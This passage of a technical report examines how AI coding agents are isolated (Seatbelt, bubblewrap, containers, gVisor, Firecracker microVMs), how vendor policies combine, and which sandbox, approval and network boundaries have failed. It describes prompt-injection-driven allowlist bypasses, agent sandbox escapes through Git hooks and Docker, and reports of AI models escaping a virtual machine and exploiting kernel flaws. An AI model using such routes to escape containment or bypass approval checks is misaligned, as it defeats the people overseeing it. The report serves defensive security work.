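5. The kernel returns a number that stands for the open file, and the test uses it to read the key.

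Step 4 protects Ana from other people who use the laptop, but not from programs that she starts herself.

### Operating-system sandboxes

Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, adds a second check to step 4. A program starts with a profile, a list of rules about files, network connections and other resources, and the kernel checks each request against it. Any program it starts must follow the same rules. According to OpenAI (June 2026), local Codex runs its commands under Seatbelt with a profile that matches the user's chosen mode. If the profile denies access to Ana's `.ssh` folder, the test cannot open the key even though her account owns it.

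On Linux, a program called bubblewrap changes step 3 instead. It gives the command a private view of the disk, in which some folders are read-only and others are missing. If bubblewrap leaves out the `.ssh` folder, the kernel reports that the key does not exist.

Codex combines bubblewrap with seccomp, a Linux feature that filters system calls before the kernel carries them out. A seccomp filter can identify which call a program is making, but it cannot read the file path, so it cannot allow access to one file and block another. It can block whole kinds of calls that a program doesn't need, which leaves less of the kernel open to attack.

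The same sandbox settings can give different protection on macOS and Linux. Anthropic's sandbox runtime protects Git hooks on both. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, so it also protects hooks in a repository that the agent creates during a session. On Linux it lists the protected paths at launch, so hooks in a repository created later are unprotected. Anthropic advises Linux users to review anything that an unattended session created.

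Escaping an operating-system sandbox means crossing its boundary, as opposed to misusing access it allows. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in the kernel, a mistake in the rules, or a program outside the sandbox that will act for the attacker. The rules are often the weakest of the three. As the section on files explained, local agents tend to leave most of the disk readable, so the test can open Ana's key without escaping.

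With this design, the computer doesn't have to start another operating system or reserve memory for one, and programs run at nearly their normal speed. However, it can be awkward to combine with other designs. Codex's Linux sandbox may fail inside a Docker container, because the container can block the operations that bubblewrap needs. In that case, OpenAI advises configuring the container as the boundary and turning off Codex's own sandbox.

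### Containers

A container uses the same Linux features as bubblewrap, plus others. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of files, network connections, user accounts and other processes. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time those processes can use.

A container also normally starts from an image, a packaged set of files, rather than from the user's own disk. When the test tries to open Ana's key, the host's kernel looks for `/home/ana` among the container's files and finds nothing, so no rule about the key is needed. But if Ana has shared her home folder with the container, the test can read the key.

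Containers share the host's kernel, and processes inside them can see some information about the host. In Daytona's container sandboxes, for example, the standard commands for counting processors and checking memory report the host's figures instead of the sandbox's limits.

An attacker can look for a flaw in any part of the kernel that the container can still reach, or in the container runtime, the program that sets up the namespaces. Blocking more system calls would reduce the risk but break more software. According to *Firecracker* (2020), a realistic container may need hundreds of system calls, along with special folders through which the kernel reports on the system. On a shared server, one kernel flaw may expose the files of every customer whose containers run there.

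### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program, written in Go, that imitates Linux closely enough to run most Linux software.

When the test tries to open the key, gVisor intercepts the call, follows the path through the container's files and checks the permissions. It needs the host's kernel only if the file is stored on the host. It can handle many other calls, such as a request for the program's process ID, without involving the host.

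A seccomp filter restricts gVisor to a small share of the host's system calls. An attacker would therefore need one flaw to take control of gVisor and probably another to break into the host's kernel. gVisor is also written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that cause security flaws in kernels written in C, as most of Linux is.

gVisor's extra kernel slows down system calls. In *The True Cost of Containing*, Young and colleagues (2019) found that simple calls took 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and that opening a file took 216 times as long. Google has since reworked how gVisor intercepts calls and handles files, so these figures are out of date, but they still indicate which work slows down most. A long calculation makes few system calls and runs at close to full speed, while installing a JavaScript project's dependencies can require opening tens of thousands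 of small files. Some programs also fail because gVisor does not implement every Linux feature.

### MicroVMs

A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor's virtualization features keep the guest out of the host's memory. A program on the host, called the virtual machine monitor, provides virtual hardware such as a disk and a network card. In a microVM, the monitor provides only a few simple devices.

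Firecracker is the best-known monitor for microVMs. Amazon built it to run many customers' programs on the same servers without having to choose between the weaker security of containers and the overhead of ordinary virtual machines (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, *Firecracker*, 2020).

If the test runs in a Firecracker microVM, its request for the key goes through these steps:

1. The guest kernel follows the path on its virtual disk and checks the permissions.
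2. If the guest kernel needs data that it does not have in memory, it requests a numbered block from the virtual disk.
3. Firecracker reads that block from a file on the host and passes it back.
4. The guest kernel finishes opening the file, or reports that it doesn't exist.

The host of a microVM handles only disk block numbers, not file paths. Ana's key is on the virtual disk only if someone put it there.

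An attacker who wants to escape a microVM usually starts by taking control of the guest kernel. The attacker then needs a flaw in the monitor, in KVM (the part of Linux that runs virtual machines) or in the host's code for handling the guest's network traffic. Vercel (2026) assumes that customers' code is hostile and already controls the guest kernel.

Firecracker has less code for attackers to exploit than older monitors do. It has about 50,000 lines, while QEMU, an older monitor, and KVM, which is commonly used with it, together have more than a million. This comparison somewhat overstates Firecracker's advantage, because Firecracker also uses KVM. A companion program called the jailer restricts Firecracker itself. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes the jailer as a second line of defence in case someone breaks out of the microVM.

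A microVM does not protect what the user shares with it, such as a project folder mounted directly in one of Docker's local sandboxes. A local MCP server registered with Docker runs on the user's computer with that computer's permissions, and the agent can call the server's tools from inside the microVM.

### What a separate kernel costs

Traditionally, the choice was between virtual machines and containers. In slides for *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift describe virtual machines as strongly isolated but slow to start and heavy on memory, and containers as quick to start and light on memory but weakly isolated.

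Firecracker removed most of the difference in memory. *Firecracker* gives the example of a server with one terabyte of memory that runs customers' functions, some of which need only 128 MB. About 8,000 functions of that size would fill the server. The table shows how much extra memory the monitors would use if each function had its own virtual machine.

| Monitor | Extra memory per virtual machine | Extra memory for 8,000 |
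|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 3 MB | 24 GB |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 13 MB | 104 GB |
| QEMU | 131 MB | 1,048 GB |

With QEMU, the overhead alone would use up the whole server. These figures leave out the memory that each guest kernel needs for itself.

A Firecracker microVM started in about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the request to create it. It handled about 13,000 small disk operations a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000 reads. The developers expected to narrow this gap considerably but not close it completely.

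As of May 2026, Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents, gave similar figures: a start-up time of about 125 milliseconds, less than 5 MiB of extra memory and a slowdown of 2 to 8% compared with running directly on the hardware. The first two match what the Firecracker project has long advertised, so they are not independent evidence of how today's services perform.

An extra tenth of a second at startup hardly matters for a coding agent that works for several minutes. Slow disk access could matter more, because installing packages and building software involve a lot of reading and writing. Vendors also have practical reasons to keep using containers. Daytona, for instance, offers virtual machines but uses containers for sandboxes that have graphics processors. Its virtual machines can do things its containers cannot, though, such as pausing a running session and resuming it later.

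### Which products use which design

| Product | What isolates the agent's commands | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, local | Seatbelt on macOS; bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux | June 2026 |
| Claude Code, local | Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, if the user turns it on | November 2026 |
| Copilot CLI | An operating-system sandbox, if the user turns it on | November 2026 |
| Codex cloud | Containers, with no further details | June 2026 |
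| Claude Code on the web | A virtual machine, with no further details | November 2026 |
| Cursor cloud agents | A virtual machine | September 2026 |
| Copilot cloud agent | A temporary machine from GitHub's automation system, normally a virtual machine | Undated |
| Docker, local | A microVM for each sandbox | October 2026 |
| E2B | A Firecracker microVM for each sandbox | 2026 |
| Vercel Sandbox | A container inside a Firecracker microVM | August 2026 |
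| Modal | gVisor | November 2026 |
| Daytona, container and GPU sandboxes | A container | December 2026 |
| Daytona, VM sandboxes | A virtual machine with its own kernel | December 2026 |

Local Codex also has a sandbox for Windows itself, which Claude Code lacks.

OpenAI's security documentation says only that Codex cloud runs in "isolated OpenAI-managed containers". It omits the most important detail, which is whether customers share a kernel. The word "container" is not enough to tell. Vercel, for example, runs customers' code in containers but gives each container its own microVM. Vercel treats the container as a convenience for developers, and when it offered rewards for breaking its sandbox in August 2026, it excluded attacks that only got from the container into the microVM.

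Daytona's documentation is clearer about the kernel. Code in its container sandboxes runs as root, which Daytona says does not affect the host. A user namespace could ensure this by treating root inside the container as an ordinary account outside it, but Daytona's isolation page mentions "dedicated namespaces" without saying whether they include a user namespace.

A customer who plans to run hostile code should ask the vendor whether each sandbox has its own kernel and who installs security updates on the host.

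### The public record of escapes

The table lists published flaws in these isolation layers. Severity is on the standard scale from 0 to 10, called CVSS.

| Flaw | Where it was | Severity | What an attacker needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runc flaws, November 2025 | Container runtime | 7.3 each | A way to start a container with custom mount settings |
| CVE-2025-2713 | gVisor | 6.8 or 7.8 | Local access as an ordinary user |
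| CVE-2026-1386 | Firecracker's jailer | 6.0 | An account on the host that could write to the jailer's folders |
| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker | 8.7 | Root in the guest and an optional setting on the host |
| CVE-2026-99999, "PwnEscape" | The host's Linux kernel | 9.3 | The ability to run code in a guest |

**Operating-system sandboxes** depend on the kernel and on the system services that programs can still reach. In March 2025, Apple fixed CVE-2025-31191, a flaw Microsoft had reported. It let an attacker who was already running code in a sandboxed Mac app escape the sandbox through the service that remembers which files the user has let the app open.

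Several serious Linux kernel flaws, including Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, became public in the spring of 2026. An attacker who could already run an ordinary program could use them to gain administrator rights. InfoQ (2026) reports that namespaces, which containers and bubblewrap rely on for isolation, block neither Copy Fail nor Dirty Frag. A seccomp filter could help if it blocked a system call that the attack needed.

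**Containers** were exposed to these kernel flaws and to the three in runc, the runtime that Docker and many other products use by default. The runc developers privately warned vendors on 16 October 2025, almost three weeks before the public notice, according to Openwall (2025). CNCF (2025), the foundation that looks after much of the software for running containers, says the danger was greatest on shared systems where people could supply their own images. An agent confined to an existing container normally can't choose its mount settings. A rented sandbox service that builds containers from customers' files was more at risk, unless it ran those containers inside a virtual machine. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 of runc fixed its three flaws.

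**gVisor** has a short public record of vulnerabilities. *CVE-2025-2713* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw that let ordinary users read restricted files. It affected only versions from before 25 March 2024, so anyone who had updated in the year before the notice was not affected.

**Firecracker** had two notable flaws in 2026. An agent inside a microVM could not directly use the one in the jailer, because the attacker already needed an account on the host, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026). The other was more serious, with a severity score of 8.7 in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026). It let someone with root in the guest, which many agents have, crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host. But it affected only hosts with an optional setting turned on, and running code on the host took further conditions, according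 to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026). AWS says none of its own services were affected.

**The host's kernel** was a bigger problem for microVMs than Firecracker itself. PwnEscape, a flaw in Linux's networking code, became public in October 2026. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a researcher used it to read host memory from one of Vercel's live sandboxes. Vercel said nobody had shown access to a customer's files or secrets. The researcher also took full control of a host, but only in a laboratory. In November, iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reported another demonstration against Firecracker.

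Another flaw that month was in KVM. Researchers used it to read 127 GB of memory from a host at the cloud company DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). The attack needed a host with an AMD processor and nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run others inside itself.

A separate kernel therefore protects against many Linux flaws but not all of them. After Copy Fail, E2B said that its customers were safe from one another because each sandbox had its own kernel and memory. That argument is sound, although Copy Fail could still give an agent administrator rights inside its own microVM. This matters little where agents already have those rights. With PwnEscape, by contrast, a guest could trigger the flaw in the host's kernel by sending network traffic.

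Every design needs updates, and customers of a hosted service have to wait for the vendor to install them. In *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026), AWS promised on 13 May to fix Fargate, a service that runs customers' containers, by 19 May for Copy Fail and by 25 May for Dirty Frag. Leaving out unneeded code also helps. According to the same bulletin, a related flaw called Fragnesia did not affect Amazon's version of Linux because it does not include the faulty component.

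### Why a count of advisories misleads

gVisor and Firecracker are probably safer than a shared kernel against hostile code because they expose less of the host to attack. The small number of advisories for them is poor evidence of whether they are safer, or by how much.

The count depends heavily on how hard people look. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had found and exploited 948 separate flaws in Linux that gave it administrator rights. The search cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per flaw, according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). The flaws were already there, so the higher count does not mean that Linux became weaker. A similar search of gVisor might also find more flaws, though gVisor has much less code.

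Vercel had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Before it offered rewards, its chief technology officer had an AI model without safeguards try to escape the sandbox, and the model failed. The two-week reward programme turned up PwnEscape. The researcher who found it also used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but directed the investigation and checked the results.

The count of recorded security flaws omits some dangerous bugs. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model escaped from an ordinary QEMU virtual machine three times, partly by using bugs that developers had fixed without recording them as security flaws. The count also includes some flaws that don't allow an escape. For example, releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor* lists one that only let an attacker shut down the sandbox.

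The records may also list a flaw under a different product from the one it endangers. They list PwnEscape as a Linux flaw, so a count of Firecracker's advisories alone would miss the most serious published threat to Firecracker sandboxes.

Severity scores are less useful for judging a particular sandbox than checking whether an agent could meet the conditions for an attack and how soon the vendor installed the fix. The gVisor flaw is "medium" under version 4 of the scoring system and "high" under version 3. Firecracker's 8.7 is higher than runc's 7.3, but the Firecracker flaw needed a setting that is off by default, while the runc flaws affected default software.

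### What no isolation layer decides

Even a flawless microVM would not stop the leak that Tuttle describes, in which a misled agent uploads the repository over an open connection. The agent needs the files for its task, so the guest kernel lets it read them, and the host forwards the upload because the network rules allow any destination. If the microVM also holds a working GitHub token, the agent can upload that too.

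Anthropic warns of data leaks for every design it compares, from the shell sandbox to the virtual machine. An agent with network access can leak whatever it can read, and an agent that can write to the project can damage the code. Even a restricted network may have gaps. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that in October 2026, researchers found that agents could get data past Vercel's network filter without breaking out of the microVM.

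Network rules and narrow credentials, such as the capability tokens in the previous section, address this danger in a container as well as in a microVM. A customer who worries mainly about prompt injection may therefore be safer with an ordinary container with no internet access than with a microVM that can reach any site. The microVM's separate kernel matters more for a customer who runs strangers' programs on a shared server, because those programs may attack the host directly.

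## Who can tighten or loosen the defaults?

An agent's access can be set at five layers: the vendor's default, an organization's policy, the settings for a repository or environment, a user's preferences, and the options for a single session. Products differ in which layer takes precedence when settings conflict, so an administrator's restriction may be final in one product but possible to override in another.

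| Product and setting | Which layer wins | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Devin, security profile | The most specific level, within the limits of any mandatory profile | August 2026 |
| Cursor cloud agents, network access | The team, if locked; otherwise the environment, then the user, then the team | September 2026 |
| Copilot cloud agent, firewall | The organization, if it has decided; otherwise the repository | August 2026 |
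| Codex cloud, internet access | The environment, once an administrator permits access | Undated |
| Claude Code on the web, network access | The environment chosen for the session | July 2026 |
| Claude Code, local | The administrator, then the command line, the user's settings for that project, the project, and the user's general settings | Undated |
| Codex, local | The administrator's requirements | Undated |
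| Docker, cloud | All allow rules count, but a deny rule beats them | November 2026 |
| E2B, public access | The sandbox, then the project | Late 2026 |
| Daytona, network access | The billing tier on tiers 1 and 2; the sandbox on tiers 3 and 4 | December 2026 |

Devin has the most levels of control. An administrator can attach a security profile to a whole enterprise, an organization, all of that organization's automations (which start sessions automatically), one automation or one session. A loose profile on one session normally replaces a strict one set for the organization. By default, only administrators can choose profiles, so ordinary members can't loosen their own sessions this way. Sessions that Devin starts to share out its work follow the same chain of profiles as the original session, so the agent can't escape a restriction by delegating.

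According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, companies can set requirements or managed defaults for local Codex. Users cannot override requirements. Managed defaults apply each time Codex starts, but users can change them during a session. If a company sets the sandbox only as a managed default, a developer can still turn it off.

Settings stored in a repository need extra care because a stranger may have written them. In local Claude Code, a project's settings override the user's general ones, with exceptions for some risky settings. For example, a project cannot switch on auto mode or skip the warning that appears before a user bypasses permission checks.

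### Union or intersection?

Suppose a company-wide policy allows GitHub and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and a second policy, chosen for one task, allows npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python. Combining the lists permits all three sites, while permitting only sites that appear on both leaves just npm. Some products instead use only one of the lists, so the same two policies can have four different results.

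| How the lists combine | GitHub | npm | PyPI | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Docker's cloud policies |
| Intersection | No | Yes | No | Devin, if the company-wide profile is mandatory |
| Company-wide list only | Yes | Yes | No | Docker's local sandboxes, if an organization policy applies |
| Task's list only | No | Yes | Yes | Devin, if the company-wide profile is only recommended |

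When policies are combined as a union, adding an allowlist cannot reduce access, so Docker's Balanced preset has no effect when Open, the default in Docker's cloud launcher, is also selected. Customers can turn off the "Always applied" switch for Open, but this only makes Open optional. The launcher keeps the policies from the previous launch in the same browser, so a user should also check that Open is no longer selected.

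A deny rule in Docker's cloud overrides any allow rule, but a default of blocking everything doesn't count as a deny rule. According to Docker's *Manage cloud network policy*, an account set to `deny-all` still permits any site allowed by the rules for a sandbox or its kit (the package that configures an agent). To keep a particular site blocked, the customer has to deny it by name. The command that displays a sandbox's policy doesn't show the full combination of rules, so Docker advises customers to try a connection and check the log.

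When a Devin session has both a mandatory profile and a profile below it, the session can reach only the sites and MCP servers that both profiles allow. If either profile limits Git access to reading, the session cannot push.

An intersection can stop useful work. In the example, a Python project's tests might fail until an administrator added PyPI to the company-wide policy. The intersection is still the safer design by Saltzer and Schroeder's standard, because people notice a site missing from the allowed list sooner than an extra one. But it works only if administrators respond quickly to reasonable requests.

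When a company has an organization policy for Docker's local sandboxes, only the organization's allow rules can grant access, but deny rules from any source apply, according to Docker's *Organization policies*. Developers can therefore tighten their own sandboxes without permission but cannot loosen them.

GitHub's method for combining Copilot policies depends on the setting. It adds a repository's firewall entries to the organization's. An MCP server, however, must pass every layer of policy, according to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026). An enterprise can also let its teams control some settings, and a developer in several teams gets the least restrictive value of each (GitHub, 2026). If an experimental team may bypass approval prompts, a developer who joins it gains that option even if their other team handles sensitive code.

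OpenAI's system for local Codex applies only the first matching group's requirements, so the order of the groups matters. For example, if a developer belongs to a group limited to read-only mode and a later group that must keep approval prompts, the rule about prompts doesn't apply. A similar problem can arise with OpenAI's policies for browser and computer use. According to *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, a policy marked "Stops after match" makes Codex skip every policy below it, including the baseline for the whole workspace.

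### What administrators can lock

Until April 2026, only repository administrators could configure Copilot's firewall. GitHub then gave organizations control over it, but by default each repository still chose its own settings, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*. As of August, a repository's administrator could still turn off the firewall unless the organization had locked it on. An organization that wants to enforce one list of sites also has to use a separate setting to stop repositories from adding their own entries, which they can do by default.

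On Cursor, a team's network setting is only a default. A user's own setting overrides it, and a saved environment's setting overrides both. Only Enterprise customers can lock the team's setting so that it applies to every member. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* states that the lock overrides members' individual preferences but doesn't specify whether it also overrides an environment's setting. An administrator should test that case before relying on the lock.

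As of July 2026, Claude Code on the web gave administrators less control over the network. They could create environments for the whole organization and choose which one members started with, but members could still create personal environments with full network access, even if the organization's environment had none. Administrators also could not apply a single allowlist to every environment in the organization.

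OpenAI's *Admin Setup* explains that Codex cloud users in an Enterprise workspace cannot give agents internet access until an administrator permits it. Users then choose which domains and request methods to allow in their own environments.

In local Claude Code, nobody can override an administrator's managed settings, but users can add to some of them. Claude Code merges the lists of allowed domains from different settings layers, so a developer can add a site to the company's list. To prevent this, an administrator has to turn on `allowManagedDomainsOnly`. With that setting on, Claude Code still blocks domains that any layer lists as blocked.

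### Policies that don't reach every agent

A strict policy that a company sets for its laptops may not apply in the cloud. Claude Code's cloud sessions follow settings that an organization distributes through Anthropic's servers, but not those it installs on employees' computers, because the sessions run on Anthropic's machines. Docker's organization policies cover only sandboxes on developers' own machines, according to Docker's *AI governance*, so a customer has to set separate rules for Docker's cloud.

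GitHub (2026) extended its managed settings to Copilot cloud agent in July 2026, warning customers that "Your governance is only as strong as its least-covered surface." The cloud agent follows the rules on plugins, but the rule against bypassing approval prompts applies only to interactive products. That exception is reasonable because nobody is watching a cloud task to answer a prompt. In September, GitHub (2026) released a preview of managed sandbox policies for JetBrains code editors. These policies let administrators control file and network access, and they lock the matching settings in the editor.

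An agent can also start without its company's latest policy. Local Codex normally downloads its cloud-managed requirements or uses a saved copy. If the download fails and it has no valid copy, it starts without them. Requirements installed on the computer itself still apply, so that is the safer place for a company's most important restrictions. Claude Code also starts by default without waiting for the latest settings from Anthropic's servers, but an administrator can make it exit if it cannot fetch them. Exiting is safer, but it stops work during an outage.

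A policy change may not affect work already under way. A running Devin session keeps its old profile until it next wakes from sleep or restarts, so an administrator who tightens a profile because an agent is misbehaving needs to stop that agent too. Docker's organization policies reach developers' machines within five minutes, while Copilot's interactive products can take about an hour to pick up a change.

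### Which protections depend on the price plan?

Many vendors charge for central control. Docker sells organization policies under a separate AI Governance subscription, and the policies cover only members with a licence. Devin's enterprise-wide profiles and Cursor's lock require enterprise accounts. A developer could avoid Docker's rules by signing in with a personal account, so Docker's *Organization governance* recommends a further control that allows only members of the organization to use sandboxes on company machines.

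Individuals can still tighten access despite these limits. A Cursor user without an Enterprise plan can choose an allowlist, but a company on a cheaper plan cannot require all its developers to use one.

Daytona's higher tiers are looser by default than its lower tiers but can be made stricter, because only customers on the higher tiers can set a policy for a single sandbox. If a customer on tier 1 or 2 supplies an allowlist when creating a sandbox, Daytona still applies the organization's restrictions. If they try to change a running sandbox's policy, Daytona returns an error.

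Vercel removed a similar barrier on 5 August 2026, when Tuttle announced that the free Hobby plan would include all of the firewall's features, among them the credential broker. A hobbyist's GitHub token can be as valuable to a thief as a paying customer's, so there is a good case for offering these controls in every plan. Central administration is easier to justify as a paid feature, because a person working alone has no one else's settings to manage.

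### Why existing customers may keep a looser default

Vendors that tighten a default often exempt existing customers. For example, when E2B made new projects private in October 2026, it left older ones public unless they had a stricter setting saved. E2B lets owners change the default for a project.

Docker kept an old default for some cloud accounts in a way that is harder to notice. If none of the policies that apply to a sandbox contains an allow rule, the account's default applies. Newer accounts block every destination by default, but accounts created before Docker changed the default still allow every destination that no rule denies. Two customers could both turn off the Open preset, select no other policy and use a kit without network rules, yet the sandbox on the newer account would be offline and the one on the older account would have open internet access.

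Vendors have good reason to make these exemptions, because a sudden change could break a customer's working product. A company that uses an E2B sandbox to show visitors a website, for instance, may depend on anonymous connections. But the exemptions also leave the old risk in place for the longest-standing customers, including those who never chose the loose setting and don't need it. A vendor's description of its current default may not apply to existing customers, so they have reason to check the settings in their own accounts.

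Vendors sometimes apply a new default to existing customers. Anthropic's switch to auto mode in August 2026 also applied to existing users who had not chosen a mode.

### Who enforces the rules on a customer's own machines?

Some customers run a vendor's agent on their own machines to give it access to internal systems or to keep code on their network. The vendor may then be unable to enforce its usual limits. GitHub's firewall, for example, doesn't work on self-hosted runners.

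Devin Outposts lets customers run Devin's sessions on machines they operate. Cognition still enforces some of a security profile from its own cloud, including the limits on MCP servers and Git access and the removal of the GitHub command-line token. The customer has to enforce the network policy:

1. Devin works out which profile applies to the session.
2. When the session joins the queue for a machine, Devin publishes its list of allowed destinations to the customer's control software.
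3. The customer's own proxy or firewall has to read that list and block everything else.
4. If the session sleeps and wakes, Devin publishes the list again, and the customer's software has to check for changes.

If the customer skips step 3, the session has whatever network access the machine has, even under a mandatory profile. This mistake is easy to miss because Devin still receives the allowlist and requests permission to reach other sites. However, a malicious package it installs can connect to any site the machine can reach.

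If the customer does enforce the list, a site that a user approves stays blocked until the customer's own system applies the change. Devin updates the session's policy but cannot change the customer's firewall.

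## Where have the boundaries of these products failed?

Researchers have found ways past all the main limits on coding agents: command approval, file access, network access and the protection of secrets. Most of the flaws were in the vendors' own products rather than in isolation layers such as runc or Firecracker. Vendors have fixed most of the flaws. The published cases are mainly demonstrations by researchers, with no known victims.

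Vendors and researchers often agree on what happened but disagree about whether to call it a code flaw, a documented limitation or a permissive default. With a code flaw, the product fails to do what its vendor intended. A documented limitation is a gap the vendor has warned customers about. A permissive default gives the agent more access than its task needs, even when the product works as designed. The label matters because a vendor that accepts that a problem is a code flaw usually fixes it and publishes a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. Customers usually have to deal with limitations and permissive defaults themselves.

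### Command approval

Cursor users can let the local agent run commands on an allowlist without asking. Cursor has fixed three flaws that let the agent run unlisted commands without asking, in versions 1.3, 2.0 and 2.3. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), the first affected only users who had turned off the default setting that requires approval for every terminal command. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* rates the severity of the second at 9.8 out of 10. That flaw also affected only users who had changed a setting, in this case by turning on automatic running.

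The third, CVE-2026-22708, became public on 14 January 2026. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, some commands built into the shell could run without approval even though they weren't on the allowlist. An attacker who had planted a prompt injection could use them to change how trusted commands behaved, so a command that looked harmless could do damage. Lisichkin (2026) found in *The Agent Security Paradox* that the attack worked even when the allowlist was empty.

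Lisichkin's employer, Pillar Security, reported the problem in August 2025. Cursor called it a "systemic issue" in September and released a fix in January. Cursor now asks the user about any command that its servers cannot classify.

Cursor had already warned that the allowlist might fail. An earlier version of its documentation said the company did "not consider it to be a security control", and *LLM Safety and Controls* still calls the list "best-effort, not a security boundary". The general weakness was documented, but this failure was also a code flaw. A user with an empty allowlist could reasonably expect that no command would run without approval.

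Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, had a similar flaw in its list of safe commands. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that Codex approved a command because its name suggested it only read information, without checking what the full command would do. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug.

Cursor made Auto-review its recommended default on 29 May 2026, according to the changelog in *Run Modes*. In this mode, Cursor runs allowlisted commands immediately, runs others in a sandbox when possible, and sends the rest to a classifier. Cursor's security page still says that terminal commands need approval by default, but the dated changelog is probably more reliable. Cursor describes all its run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

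In another disputed case, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* that a repository could run commands in Cursor before the user had decided whether to trust the project. Cursor fixed the problem in three days, then closed the report as "informative", a label that bug-reporting programmes typically use for reports they don't accept as vulnerabilities.

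Cursor also has a workspace trust setting, which lets users open an unfamiliar project in a restricted mode. The setting is off by default, and the restricted mode breaks the AI features. Cursor advises people to open untrusted repositories in a basic text editor instead, which is safe but little help to someone who wants an agent to examine the code.

### File boundary

In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed CVE-2025-59532, a bug that could make the sandbox in local Codex treat a folder chosen by the model as the workspace, even if that folder was outside the one where the user had started the session. A misled agent could then have changed files and run commands with the permissions of the Codex process. The sandbox's network block still worked, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025).

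OpenAI treated this as a code flaw and fixed it in Codex CLI 0.39.0 and version 0.4.12 of its editor extension. Its advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with reporting it. A month earlier, OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025) had described another way Codex could overwrite files outside its folder if a user ran it in a malicious project.

Cursor later fixed a very similar flaw. Its sandbox, on by default, let a command write to its own working folder, and the agent could set that folder to one outside the project, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-50548*. A second flaw was in the check that decides whether a file is inside the project. If the check failed, Cursor wrote the file without asking, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026). Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a failed check should have blocked the write.

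Cato AI Labs found two flaws in Cursor, both rated 9.8 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026). Either flaw could have let an agent take control of the user's account on the computer. Cursor fixed them in version 3.0 on 2 April 2026, more than six months after OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake of its own.

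An agent can also escape the sandbox by changing a file inside the project that an unsandboxed program later runs, as the section on files explained. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) reports that Cursor failed to protect some of Git's settings, so an agent could make Git run commands outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5.

In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven findings, most of which involved a trusted program outside the sandbox. Google makes two of the products, Gemini CLI and the code editor Antigravity.

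| Product | What failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An extension outside the sandbox ran a program that the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | The sandbox protected Git's data only under its usual folder name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Cursor ran hooks from the project outside the sandbox | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | The list of safe commands checked names, not effects | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
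| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could give work to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox allowed anything it did not specifically block | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task that the agent had written | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |

Google downgraded both Antigravity findings because it considered them hard to exploit. An attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a repository that contained hidden instructions. Google did not patch either one, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

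Google's argument is weak for a coding agent, because developers routinely download other people's projects and ask agents to work on them. The macOS finding also reflects a design flaw, because a sandbox that allows access by default violates the principle of fail-safe defaults.

A sandbox can stop an agent from directly changing the rest of the disk, even if it cannot make the agent's output safe to run. Pillar therefore goes too far when it concludes that an agent was "never sandboxed in the first place" if it can write files that other systems later use. Pillar also sells a product that monitors handoffs like these between agents and other programs, so it has a commercial interest in defining the problem broadly. Its individual findings are stronger evidence, because vendors accepted them and fixed most.

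### Network boundary

CVE-2025-66479 affected Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the software behind Claude Code's sandbox. If a policy listed no allowed domains, the runtime did not enforce its network limits, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025). A user who meant to block every site could leave them all open. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, so the people affected had chosen to add protection.

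On 26 November 2025, Anthropic released a fix for the flaw listed in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), and the public record followed on 4 December. The flaw's severity score is only 1.8, but that is a poor guide for someone who had turned off network access to protect private code, because the flaw removed that protection entirely.

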